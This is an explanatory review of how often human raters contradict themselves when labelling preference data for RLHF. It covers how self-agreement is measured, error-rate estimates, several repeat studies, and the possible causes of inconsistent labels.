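# Inconsistent Judgements by the Same Rater in Human Feedback, and Whether Flagging Them Improves Preference Data

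## What does it mean for a rater to be inconsistent, and how is it measured?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) methods train language models on people's judgements of model outputs. A person, called a rater, compares two or more responses to the same request and picks the one they think is better. The developer records each choice as a preference label and collects many thousands of them. The developer uses these labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores any response, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

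A rater is inconsistent when they give different judgements of the same case, or of near-identical cases that differ only in features that should not matter. The method assumes that a label reflects something fairly stable in the rater. This is often true, but a rater given the same pair again a few days later will sometimes pick the other response.

### From a judgement to a reward model

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chat assistants that keep notes about their users, includes a real pair of responses with its label. A participant had asked whether to watch "them" all at once or over several evenings that week, without saying what "them" meant. Response A recommended one sitting for up to about three hours and several evenings for anything longer, and asked for the titles. The model wrote response B with access to notes about the participant. One note mentioned a Spider-Man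 trilogy, and B recommended one film a night over three evenings. The participant had five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and chose "B slightly better" without giving a reason.

The label contains nothing more. The same person could plausibly choose differently on another day, since A is careful with a vague question and B saves a step by guessing.

Rating formats vary. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales that force a choice. Developers commonly reduce either one to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards how strongly the rater preferred a response. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36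 pairwise comparisons per request.

To get from comparisons to scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of an accompanying course, derives it in a few steps. Give each response a positive strength, and let the chance that a rater prefers A to B be A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Now write each strength as the exponential of a score r, which can be any number, positive or negative. The formula becomes

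P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. If the reward model has B one point ahead, a label for B costs it 0.31 and a label for A costs it 1.31, so two contradictory labels on one pair push the scores in opposite directions.

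The formula allows for inconsistency. If it describes one rater's repeated, independent choices, a one-point lead means that the rater would give the same answer twice only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). On a close call, where the two responses seem almost equally good, it would be odd if the rater never wavered. The formula cannot show where the 27% of contrary labels came from. They may come from the same people on another day or from other people with different tastes, and the reward model treats both alike.

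### Disagreeing with others and disagreeing with oneself

Psychologists studied this problem long before language models. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) begins with a choice between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Some people take the cash and others gamble, but the same person may also choose differently when asked twice. Part or all of the apparent difference between people could therefore come from individuals changing their answers.

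The same doubt applies to preference labels. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Agreement would be about 73% if they all had identical preferences but each slipped at random on about 16% of judgements. It would also be about 73% if nobody ever slipped but any two raters had opposite preferences on roughly a quarter of the pairs. Asking each rater to judge the same pairs again would distinguish these cases, because raters would agree with themselves about 73% of the time in the first case and 100% in the second. The difference matters because collecting more votes per pair averages out slips but also outvotes real minority preferences.

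Inconsistency also isn't always random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes raters' fairly stable characteristics, the focus of most research on rater bias, from changes within one rater caused by the conditions of the work.

Most datasets cannot show whether a rater is consistent, because they almost never contain a second judgement of the same item by the same rater. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) chose the two datasets in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF labels reflect real preferences, partly because the same person rarely rates the same output again in more widely used datasets. Cost presumably explains much of this, since a repeat takes as long as a fresh pair and seems to add nothing new. Rankings also hide inconsistency. The 36 comparisons derived from one ranking of nine responses can never contradict each other, however unsure the rater was,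 because a ranking puts all the responses in a single order. Outsiders can seldom check developers' data. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

Language research in general has the same gap. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched the Anthology of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main archive, on 14 September 2022. The search returned 138 publications. After removing duplicates, they kept the 56 in which people had labelled the same items twice and the paper reported how well the two rounds matched. They put this at under 0.07% of the archive's more than 80,000 papers, but acknowledge that the figure overstates the neglect somewhat, because many of those papers involve no human labelling. More than half of the 56 concern machine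 translation. Fifteen don't give enough information to tell how long raters waited between rounds, and most of the rest repeated items within the same session. Where the papers gave a reason for collecting repeats, it was usually quality control, and none suggested that a rater's inconsistency could itself be informative. The count predates most work on preference labels for chat models, but the gap has not obviously closed since. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) still describes self-agreement as something researchers measure far more rarely than agreement between people.

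Abercrombie and colleagues also propose interpreting agreement between raters alongside each rater's agreement with themselves. If raters differ from one another but each gives the same answer both times, the item probably allows several legitimate views. If they differ and also change their own answers, the item is ambiguous or hard, or the raters were careless. Raters should rarely agree with each other while contradicting themselves, unless public values changed between the rounds. The paper's own test did not support this scheme. Sixteen raters judged 50 items twice in each of four classification tasks, and two researchers then marked items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. These categories did not explain the agreement rates (p = 0.26), and the researchers had trouble agreeing on them. A test with so few raters hardly refutes the scheme, but the scheme is not yet a reliable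 way to decide why a particular preference label is unstable.

### Ways of asking twice

The simplest test is an exact repeat, in which the rater sees the same pair again after a delay, with the first answer hidden. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this with ten participants, who returned after three days and judged 75 stored pairs again. An exact repeat can detect instability from any source, including lapses of attention and real wavering, but it cannot distinguish between them. A rater who recognises the pair may also repeat the old answer from memory, in which case the match is not evidence of a stable judgement.

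Waiting longer weakens memory but gives people time to change their minds. Two of the papers in the review by Abercrombie and colleagues varied the interval on purpose. One compared a week, two weeks and a month on a task of matching words across translations, and the other compared intervals from minutes to days on rating scales. In both, self-agreement fell as the interval grew, which is what fading memory would produce and also what drifting judgement would produce. Shvets left between five weeks and ten months before the same expert reader divided and labelled the same Sumerian myths again. Recall can hardly have played much part there, though a reading has plenty of time to change in ten months. (This was a single reader, and the task is a long way from comparing chat responses.)

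*True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) describes a cleverer design from research on gambles. The same choice appears twice in one block of, say, 50 trials, with many other choices between as fillers, and the person then completes more blocks, perhaps on other days. Two answers within a block presumably come from the same underlying preference, so a mismatch there counts as error. If both answers change from one block to the next, that counts as a change of preference. In one made-up example, a person picks A both times in each of the first eight blocks and B both times in each of the next twelve. This person never makes an error, but a researcher who had only the first and last blocks would find a contradiction. Birnbaum also cites real cases in which someone reversed all twenty choices between blocks. Fillers may work less well for preference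 labels, because gambles look much alike, whereas a response about a film trilogy is easy to recognise an hour later.

Near-identical cases avoid the problem of raters remembering their earlier answers, because the wording differs. Ghafouri and colleagues used a numerical measure of similarity in meaning to search two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a gap of 15 points or more on a 100-point scale as a contradiction. One rater gave a harmfulness score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and a score of 0 to a reworded version of essentially the same request. An exact repeat could not have exposed this sensitivity to wording. However, someone must decide which differences should not matter. Of the seven PluriHarms pairs above the similarity cut-off, the researchers judged only three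 to be equivalent, because one prompt was more harmful in each of the other four. A system that relied on the similarity score alone would have flagged raters for noticing those differences. These datasets also record scores for single items, so the method needs adapting before it applies to choices between two responses, where a small edit to either response can legitimately change a close decision.

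Swapping the display order is an easier change. A rater who always picks the response on the left will choose the same response on every exact repeat, but a different one whenever the order is swapped. Researchers have shuffled the order since the early days of RLHF; *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) did so in its final comparisons of models. Shuffling stops this habit from favouring one model over another, but it doesn't reveal which raters have the habit, because each pair still appears in only one order. To detect it, researchers need the same rater to judge both orders, along with some unswapped repeats to show how many mismatches come from ordinary error. Researchers often run this check on language models that act as judges; *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) ran comparisons in both orders before settling on a judge's final label.

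Another test of consistency keeps the items the same and changes the question. Lambert's *Lecture 8* includes a pair of answers that would suit this test: "Paris" alone, and a version that adds a date and the Eiffel Tower. A rater might choose the fuller answer when comparing the two, yet give the shorter one a higher score when rating each alone. Economists and psychologists have studied such reversals since 1971, mostly with bets, where people choose one bet and then put a higher price on the other. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* observes that reversals in one direction far outnumber those in the other, which on its face does not look like chance, but objects that this informal argument tests an unstated model of random error. The same caution applies to preference labels, because a mismatch between a score and a choice combines the effect of the format with random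 noise, and it does not show whether the score or the choice is closer to the rater's own view.

None of these checks can catch a rater who misreads a criterion the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable, even if the developer meant something else.

### From repeats to an error rate

The simplest measure of self-agreement is the share of repeated cases on which a rater's two judgements match. This requires deciding what counts as a match. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* considered only which response the rater preferred, so "much better" followed by "slightly better" for the same response counted as agreement. The percentage also overstates consistency, because some judgements match by chance. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) notes that on two-way comparisons a random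 rater would agree with anyone half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e the share that chance would produce, given how often the rater uses each answer, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

If 82 of 100 repeated judgements match and chance agreement is 50%, kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

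The chance term can change kappa a lot. Suppose the researcher records each label as "picked the longer response" or "picked the shorter one", and the rater picks the longer one 90% of the time in both rounds. Chance agreement is now 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the same 82 matches give a kappa of zero. Kappa can therefore be low even when raw agreement is fairly high. In the classification tasks of Abercrombie and colleagues, average self-agreement was 74.2% and average kappa only 0.23. For preference labels recorded as left or right, with the order shuffled, chance agreement will usually be close to 50%, and kappa adds little to the plain percentage.

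Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement as α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing answers, and on graded scales such as five-point labels, it can count a near miss as less serious than a reversal. In the example of 82 matches with evenly split answers, alpha is also 0.64. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value. A rater can be highly self-consistent and still disagree with others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.627 between two language-model judges, just below the 0.667 threshold, even though one of the judges gave identical scores across three runs on 94% of items.

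None of these measures directly gives the chance that a single label is wrong. For that one needs a model of error, and the simplest assumes that the rater has a definite preference on each pair and that each judgement comes out the wrong way round with probability e. Two judgements match when both are right or both are wrong, so self-agreement is

s = (1 − e)² + e².

Solving for e, and taking the root below one half, gives

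e = (1 − √(2s − 1)) / 2.

With s = 0.82, the square root is 0.8 and e is 10%. The rater contradicts themselves on 18% of pairs but errs on only 10% of judgements, because an error in just one of the two judgements produces a contradiction. Of the 82 matches, about one will be a pair on which the rater was wrong both times. When chance agreement is 50%, kappa equals (1 − 2e)², so a kappa of 0.64 is equivalent to an error rate of 10%. A hundred repeats give only a rough estimate, with sampling error leaving self-agreement between about 73% and 88%, and e between about 6% and 16%.

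The formula also depends on errors being equal and independent. Birnbaum sets out the underlying model, in which the error rate e is the same whichever option the person truly prefers, errors do not influence each other, and e is below one half. Errors are no longer independent if the rater remembers the old answer and repeats it. If this happens on 30% of pairs, self-agreement rises from 82% to 87%, and the formula returns an error rate of 7% when the true rate is still 10%. A real change of mind between rounds raises the estimate instead, because it creates a contradiction without any error.

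Researchers can at least check whether switches are equally common in both directions. Random error should produce about as many switches from the shorter response to the longer as from the longer to the shorter. If 16 of 18 switches went the same way, something other than random error would have to be involved.

The assumption that error rates are equal across pairs is the least believable one for preference labels. The Bradley-Terry model implies more flips on close calls, and in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* raters repeated "much better" judgements more often than "slightly better" ones, though the numbers were small. If a rater is certain about 64 pairs and tosses a coin on the other 36, self-agreement is again 82%. But the error rate is 50% on the 36 pairs and zero on the 64, which averages 18%, while the formula gives 10%. Whenever error rates vary across pairs, the formula underestimates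 the true average. Richer models need more repeats. In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum allowed two error rates for each choice problem and had 220 participants judge every problem four times to estimate them.

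## How often do raters contradict themselves?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people compared the same pairs of chat responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response on 51 of 75 pairs (68%). These are real preference labels, but the sample is very small. Some larger studies cover other kinds of judgement, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. The highest contradiction rates for existing feedback datasets include many judgements that do not contradict each other.

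### The same pairs after three days

The full study had 87 participants, who compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. A model had written one answer with access to notes about the participant and the other without. When participants judged pairs a second time, they again preferred the response they had originally called "much better" on 34 of 46 pairs (73.9%), and the one they had called "slightly better" on 17 of 29 (58.6%).

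With 75 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is about 57% to 77%. The separate intervals are wider, at 60% to 84% for "much better" and 41% to 75% for "slightly better". If strength of preference made no difference, a gap this large would still appear by chance about one time in six. People plausibly repeat their strong preferences more reliably, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but these data alone are not enough to establish that.

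Even those intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 75 comparisons as independent when they come from only ten people. If some people are more consistent than others, and outcomes for the same person correlate at 0.1, the overall interval widens to about 54% to 80%. People who come back for a second session may also be more careful than those who don't.

Under a simple model of equal, independent errors, 68% self-agreement implies that 20% of individual judgements are the wrong way round (13% to 32%, using the narrower interval). The rate of outright reversals is probably lower, because a change from "A slightly better" to "about the same" also counts as a mismatch. Participants chose the middle option in 148 of the study's 821 usable judgements, so some of the 24 mismatches may well be changes of this kind.

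It is hard to say whether ordinary raters would do better or worse. The participants were judging answers to their own questions and presumably knew what they wanted, whereas a contractor usually has to guess what a stranger wanted. But the participants' needs could have changed by the time of the repeat. Someone who asked how to spread some films over a week may have already watched them. The researchers kept only the 15 of 100 pairs in which the notes changed the answer most. This rules out near-copies, though two very different answers can still be equally good.

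Because self-agreement was low for "slightly better" labels, the researchers tested their reward models only on "much better" labels, which left 291 pairs. Their best model predicted 72.8% of these correctly, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% self-agreement. But a model's accuracy can exceed self-agreement. If errors are random, 73.9% self-agreement means that about 15% of labels are wrong, and a model that always predicted each person's steady preference would match about 85% of the labels.

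### Contradictions in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues had far more data, drawn from two datasets. PRISM contains people's conversations with language models and the scores they gave the responses. PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. They calculated the cosine similarity of every two prompts that the same person had rated, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The cut-off for treating two prompts as similar was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody had rated an identical prompt twice. They set the threshold for a contradiction at 15 points because that is about one standard deviation of the score differences within a single rater.

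By this count, raters contradicted themselves on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and on 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). The researchers also calculated a rate for each rater, and the median was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. They conclude that inconsistency is routine for the typical rater and doesn't come from a few unreliable people.

The two PRISM figures, a pooled rate of 19.9% and a median of 56.4%, probably describe different sets of pairs. A median can exceed a pooled rate if a few consistent raters contribute many of the pairs, but the appendix suggests a different explanation. It lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same 0.9 cut-off, of which 54.9% are contradictions, and the median seems to belong with that larger set. So does the average gap of 23.7 points that the paper reports next to the 19.9%. If only a fifth of pairs were 15 or more points apart, those pairs would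 have to average almost 60 points apart to produce that mean, even if every other pair fell just short of 15. The appendix mentions a wider pool of candidates but doesn't explain what widened it.

A bigger problem is that in most of the PRISM contradictions, the rater was scoring two different responses. The prompt was identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but the response was identical in only 65. In the other 71, giving different scores may be perfectly reasonable. Requiring the same model as well left 44 cases.

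These 44 cases are the most convincing part of the PRISM analysis. One person scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 89 and then 15 to an accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache. On average, the two scores were 35 points apart.

The researchers sorted the 44 cases into four types. They called 25 of them non-attitudes, where the rater seemed to have no real preference and gave a number because the task required one. Their main example is the "Hello" exchange, since it is hard to think of a view about greetings that would explain all three scores. They classed 14 as constructed preferences, which raters form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. One rater gave 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, and may have seen it as balanced on one occasion and evasive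 on the other. Four cases were measurement artifacts, where the rater had apparently misread something. In one, the model had repeated the user's message, and the rater scored it 47 and 1. The last case was a real but unsettled view about a model that agreed with a political statement.

The 57% figure is the share of non-attitudes among the 44 cases, not among preference labels in general. The researchers selected all 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points, and they acknowledge that they therefore can't tell how common each type is among consistent ratings. They also don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores both times, so readers can't calculate a rate of self-agreement even from this cleanest part of the data. The sorting is also partly circular, because a coder recorded what kind of content each case involved and whether a stable preference about it was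 plausible, then used those answers to choose the type. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, which the coding rules nearly guarantee.

These may also not have been separate occasions. The paper describes them that way but gives no interval between them. PRISM participants wrote their own messages and usually scored more than one response to each. One of the 44 prompts is "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice," with scores of 100 and 50 for the same reply. A person could type exactly the same sentence in two conversations and get an identical answer, but two copies of the reply within one turn seem more likely. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which may be a default position on the scale rather than an opinion. The scores would still be inconsistent, but they would be poor evidence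 that people's views change over time.

### What remains of the PluriHarms figure

The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from just seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. The researchers did not consider four of these pairs equivalent. In one of those four, the milder prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps about its eighth-grade students. Of 95 raters, 47 scored the request for personal details more than 15 points higher. Those 47 are classed as consistent in the detailed analysis but counted as contradictions in the headline rate.

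Across the four pairs, 106 of the 240 supposed contradictions (44%) are of this kind. The main text and the appendix define "consistent" differently for these pairs, but only the appendix's definition fits the totals. On another 31 comparisons, raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher, which is harder to defend.

That leaves the three pairs the researchers judged equivalent. On these, 82 of 281 comparisons (29.2%) were more than 15 points apart, and 47 (16.7%) were more than 30 points apart. The rate varied a great deal:

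- 11% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives
- 37% for two questions about how to reverse-engineer an app
- 42% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, including the person who gave scores of 100 and 0

The Goldman Sachs questions averaged 6 out of 100, so almost everyone agreed that they were harmless and raters had little reason to change their answers. Without these questions, the rate is 39%. In the reactor pair, raters gave one version an average of 80 and the other 65, which suggests that many of them reacted to the wording in the same way. "Ignoring alarms" may sound worse than "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". If so, part of the 42% is a shared response to wording, and averaging over more raters would not remove it.

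The 29.2% is the most useful figure in the study, but it depends on three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged equivalent. In a follow-up survey, two of 15 participants (about 13%) changed their ratings by 15 points or more on reworded prompts. That survey is too small to confirm or challenge the 29.2%.

The rate at which raters change their scores doesn't translate directly into the rate at which they reverse their preference labels. A rater who scores two responses at 80 and 70 on Monday and at 60 and 50 on Thursday has moved 20 points on each, but still prefers the same one. If the scores instead go from 71 and 70 to 70 and 71, each has moved only one point, but the label has reversed.

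### Do inconsistent raters judge harm more leniently?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing highly inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. However, this analysis measures inconsistency differently, without using repeated judgements, so the result doesn't make a strong case for finding raters who contradict themselves.

The researchers sorted the prompts into 36 harm themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and kept only labels on which three language models agreed. For each rater with at least five prompts in a theme, they calculated the variance of the rater's scores in that theme and divided it by the variance expected from random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores within the theme are as spread out as a random set of their scores, while a low ratio means the scores count as consistent.

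They split the raters at the median ratio. The half with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and across raters the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. To test the effect on majority verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the low-ratio half and for 11 when they drew only from the high-ratio half. The appendix does not show how these counts lead to 18.6%.

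A rater can give widely different scores within a theme without contradicting themselves, because the prompts can differ in severity. Prompts about privacy, for example, can be mild or serious, and a rater who gives one 20 and another 90 may be paying closer attention than a rater who gives both 90, even though the second rater counts as more consistent when consistency is measured by spread.

The scale could also produce much of the link with leniency. Scores between 0 and 100 that average 50 can have a standard deviation of up to 50, but scores that average 90 can have one of at most 30. Raters near the top of the scale have less room to vary, so they will tend to look consistent even if they would not repeat their answers. Dividing by the rater's own overall spread corrects for this for a rater who gives high scores everywhere. It does not help much with someone who gives harmless prompts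 0 and nearly everything in the harmful themes 95, because the overall spread is then large and the spread within those themes tiny. The appendix contains no check for this, such as a comparison of raters who have the same average score in a theme but different spreads.

Panels of five also change their verdicts by chance, especially on prompts that divide people evenly. The appendix doesn't include the natural comparison, which is with a randomly chosen half of the raters. The researchers did test whether demographic, political or psychological traits predict the ratio. These traits explain almost nothing, but this result is also about spread. The researchers leave open whether filtering by their measures would improve a reward model. This evidence doesn't support citing 18.6% as the effect of removing people who contradict themselves.

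### Repeats within one session

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether language models all write alike, includes a cleaner test on chat responses. Eight people rated pairs of responses for similarity on a five-point scale. They gave an overall score first and, a day later, separate scores for meaning and form. In each round, they saw three of their pairs a second time, at least 12 items after the first, with the two responses in the opposite order.

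Each question had 24 repeats. Raters gave the same score on 16 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no score moved by more than one point. Two different raters were within one point of each other only 78% to 84% of the time. Raters agreed with themselves more than with each other, but with only 24 repeats, the true rate of changes larger than one point could still be about 12%.

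The 16 exact matches out of 24 (67%) are not very comparable to the 68% for preference labels after three days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* ignored changes in strength, while the similarity study counted any change as a mismatch. Raters in the similarity study could also remember a pair from a dozen items earlier. And similarity is a more factual question than preference, since two people with opposite tastes can agree that two answers are alike. Preferences would probably not be steadier under the same conditions.

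### Choices between two kidney patients

In the largest of these repeat tests, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. A short table described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices in a session and could return for up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time.

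The analysis covers 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, so each of them faced the same six choices between two patients six to ten times. For each choice, the researchers counted how often a person went against their own most common answer. On average, people did this 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

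These percentages measure how often a person departs from their own usual answer, which is lower than how often two of their answers differ. If a person departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, two of their answers will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, of the time. A range of 6% to 20% therefore means that roughly 11% to 32% of repeated pairs differ. The measure also understates how inconsistent very unsteady people are, because the "usual" answer is whichever one they gave more often. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would, on average, appear to depart from their usual answer only 34% of the time.

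An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), shows how much the rate depends on which cases people see. The researchers ran two experiments with up to ten sessions over two weeks, and analysed 19 people in one and 52 in the other. In the larger experiment, on average, people departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on three choices that nearly everyone made the same way, and 12% to 14% of the time on three that divided people. Given how much individuals varied, two answers from the same person to one of these harder choices would differ about a fifth of the time. The overall average was about 7% because the researchers had made half of the repeated choices easy.

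Preference datasets also mix easy and difficult pairs, in proportions that weren't chosen to measure rater consistency. Raters should rarely contradict themselves when comparing responses from an old model and a much better one, but the same raters should do so much more often when comparing two responses from the same strong model.

Careless clicks probably don't explain much of the instability. After each choice in the larger experiment, a window showed participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of the repeated choices. Most seem to have meant what they chose at the time, though some people no doubt confirm such messages without reading them.

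Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. In the larger experiment, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. Part of the disagreement between sessions comes from fitting the models. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without errors, the models still agreed only 89% of the time.

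Rates are similar for other moral questions. According to Boerstler and colleagues, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) found that 8% to 20% of participants changed their answer in sacrificial dilemmas, where people decide whether to sacrifice some lives to save others.

The kidney choices resemble preference labelling in form, since people pick one of two options and the order changes. Like gambles, they are probably harder to recognise on a repeat than chat responses. But participants in the larger 2024 experiment typically took only six or seven seconds per choice, while reading two long responses takes far longer and gives a tired rater more to overlook. The participants were also laypeople making hypothetical decisions, and both studies excluded answers from sessions in which people failed attention checks. The results suggest that attentive people contradict themselves fairly often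 on difficult comparisons, but they don't give the rate for a particular preference dataset.

### The rates side by side

The table gives every result as the share that differed, so a higher number always means less consistency, but the measures are still too different to average. Other studies, such as Kreutzer and colleagues' work on translation ratings, report agreement coefficients, which are not percentages of matching answers.

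| Study | What people judged | Repeats and delay | What counts as different | Share that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which chat response they preferred | 75 repeats by 10 people, after three days | No longer preferring the same response | 32% (95% interval 23–43%); 26% after "much better", 41% after "slightly better" |
| Qiu and colleagues | Similarity of two chat responses, from 1 to 5 | 24 repeats per question by 8 people, at least 12 items later | Any change in the score | 33% overall, 25% for form, 21% for meaning |
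| Keswani and colleagues | Which patient should get a kidney | 404 people, 6 choices shown 6–10 times, sessions about 45 hours apart | Departing from the person's own usual answer | 6–20%, depending on the choice |
| Boerstler and colleagues, larger experiment | Which patient should get a kidney | 52 people, 6 choices shown up to 20 times over two weeks | Departing from the person's own usual answer | 1% or less on easy choices, 12–14% on divisive ones |
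| Ghafouri and colleagues, PluriHarms | Harmfulness of reworded prompts, from 0 to 100 | 281 comparisons on three pairs of prompts, delay not stated | Scores more than 15 points apart | 29% |
| Ghafouri and colleagues, PRISM | Quality of responses to near-identical prompts | 683 comparisons, many with different responses, delay not stated | Scores at least 15 points apart | 20%, which is not a rate for true repeats |

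## Why does the same person judge the same case differently?

Suppose a rater compares the two answers about the film trilogy twice. On Monday the rater prefers the one that guesses, and on Thursday the one that asks for the titles. The rater may have skimmed one of the answers, may find them so close that either could win, or might not care which is better. The rater may also have been thinking on Monday about the time a guess saves, and on Thursday about the chance that it's wrong. Or a few days of labelling may have taught the rater that guesses often go wrong. Each explanation would account for the two contradictory labels, but their other predictions differ.

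### Lapses and close calls

Inattention is the simplest explanation. A tired or distracted rater misreads a response or clicks the wrong one, and would correct the label on a second look. These mistakes should occur on easy pairs as well as hard ones, so errors on easy pairs can be used to estimate how often raters are inattentive. If inattentive raters pick at random, half their picks are right by luck, so the rate of inattention is about twice the error rate on easy pairs. In the larger kidney experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, that error rate was at most 1%, which suggests raters were inattentive on at most about 2% of judgements. Inattention would then explain only about one percentage point of the 12% to 14% inconsistency on divisive choices.

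This argument is weaker for chat responses, because raters may skim long ones. Skimming does little harm when one response is plainly better, so the inconsistency it causes appears mostly in close cases and can be mistaken for the effect of difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items. Those checks help rule out raters who are generally careless, but they are less able to rule out occasional lapses by careful raters.

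A rater can judge the same close case differently without making a mistake. Random utility theory assumes that the rater's value for response A at any moment is a stable score plus a random error, r(A) + ε(A), and similarly for B. The rater picks the response with the higher total, so the chance of picking A is the chance that ε(B) − ε(A) is smaller than r(A) − r(B). If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, their difference follows the logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry model.

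Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, and they accept that training on such a weak preference can be defensible. The Bradley-Terry model represents this preference as a stable 1.1-point lead for A, yet two answers from this rater would conflict 37.5% of the time. Weak but stable preferences could explain the lower self-agreement for "slightly better" labels in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, but so could raters with no opinion, who would presumably avoid "much better".

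### No opinion, or one formed on the spot

Some answers may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same survey question at different times correlated only weakly on several political issues. Many people seemed to answer almost at random, and Converse called such answers non-attitudes. Later work by Jon Krosnick suggests that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the distribution of answers changes dramatically when a survey includes a "don't know" option.

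Weak correlations alone don't prove that people lack opinions, because a noisy question about a stable opinion would produce them too. Converse's results also don't establish how often raters lack opinions when they give preference labels, because, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract political question. Their sorting of the PRISM cases doesn't establish that rate either.

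When shown the same pair repeatedly, a rater with no opinion and a rater who finds two good responses exactly equal will both split their answers evenly. Slightly improving one response could distinguish them, because the rater who values both equally should then prefer the improved one, while the rater with no opinion should remain as erratic as before. Raters with no opinion can also look perfectly consistent if they have a habit, such as always choosing the longer response.

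Another possibility is that people do form a real preference, but only when someone asks. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. In his view, people build a judgement from whatever considerations seem relevant, rather than carrying a complete ranking of options in their heads. John Zaller described political opinions in a similar way. A person holds many considerations, some of which conflict, and answers from the ones that come to mind.

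Suppose a rater prefers the answer that guesses when thinking about saving time, but prefers the clarifying question when thinking about errors. If saving time comes to mind 75% of the time, the rater chooses the guess 75% of the time, just like the rater with a stable 1.1-point preference. But a previous item about a serious misunderstanding might bring errors to mind and reverse the usual choice, which random utility with fixed scores cannot explain. Construction also predicts that the same wording will push many raters in the same direction. If so, collecting more votes will not cancel the error.

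### A standard that changes with practice

Raters may also learn what they are looking for as they work. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) calls this concept evolution. Someone sorting pictures into "cat" and "not cat" has to decide whether a lion or a poster of a cat counts, and may label a later lion differently from the first.

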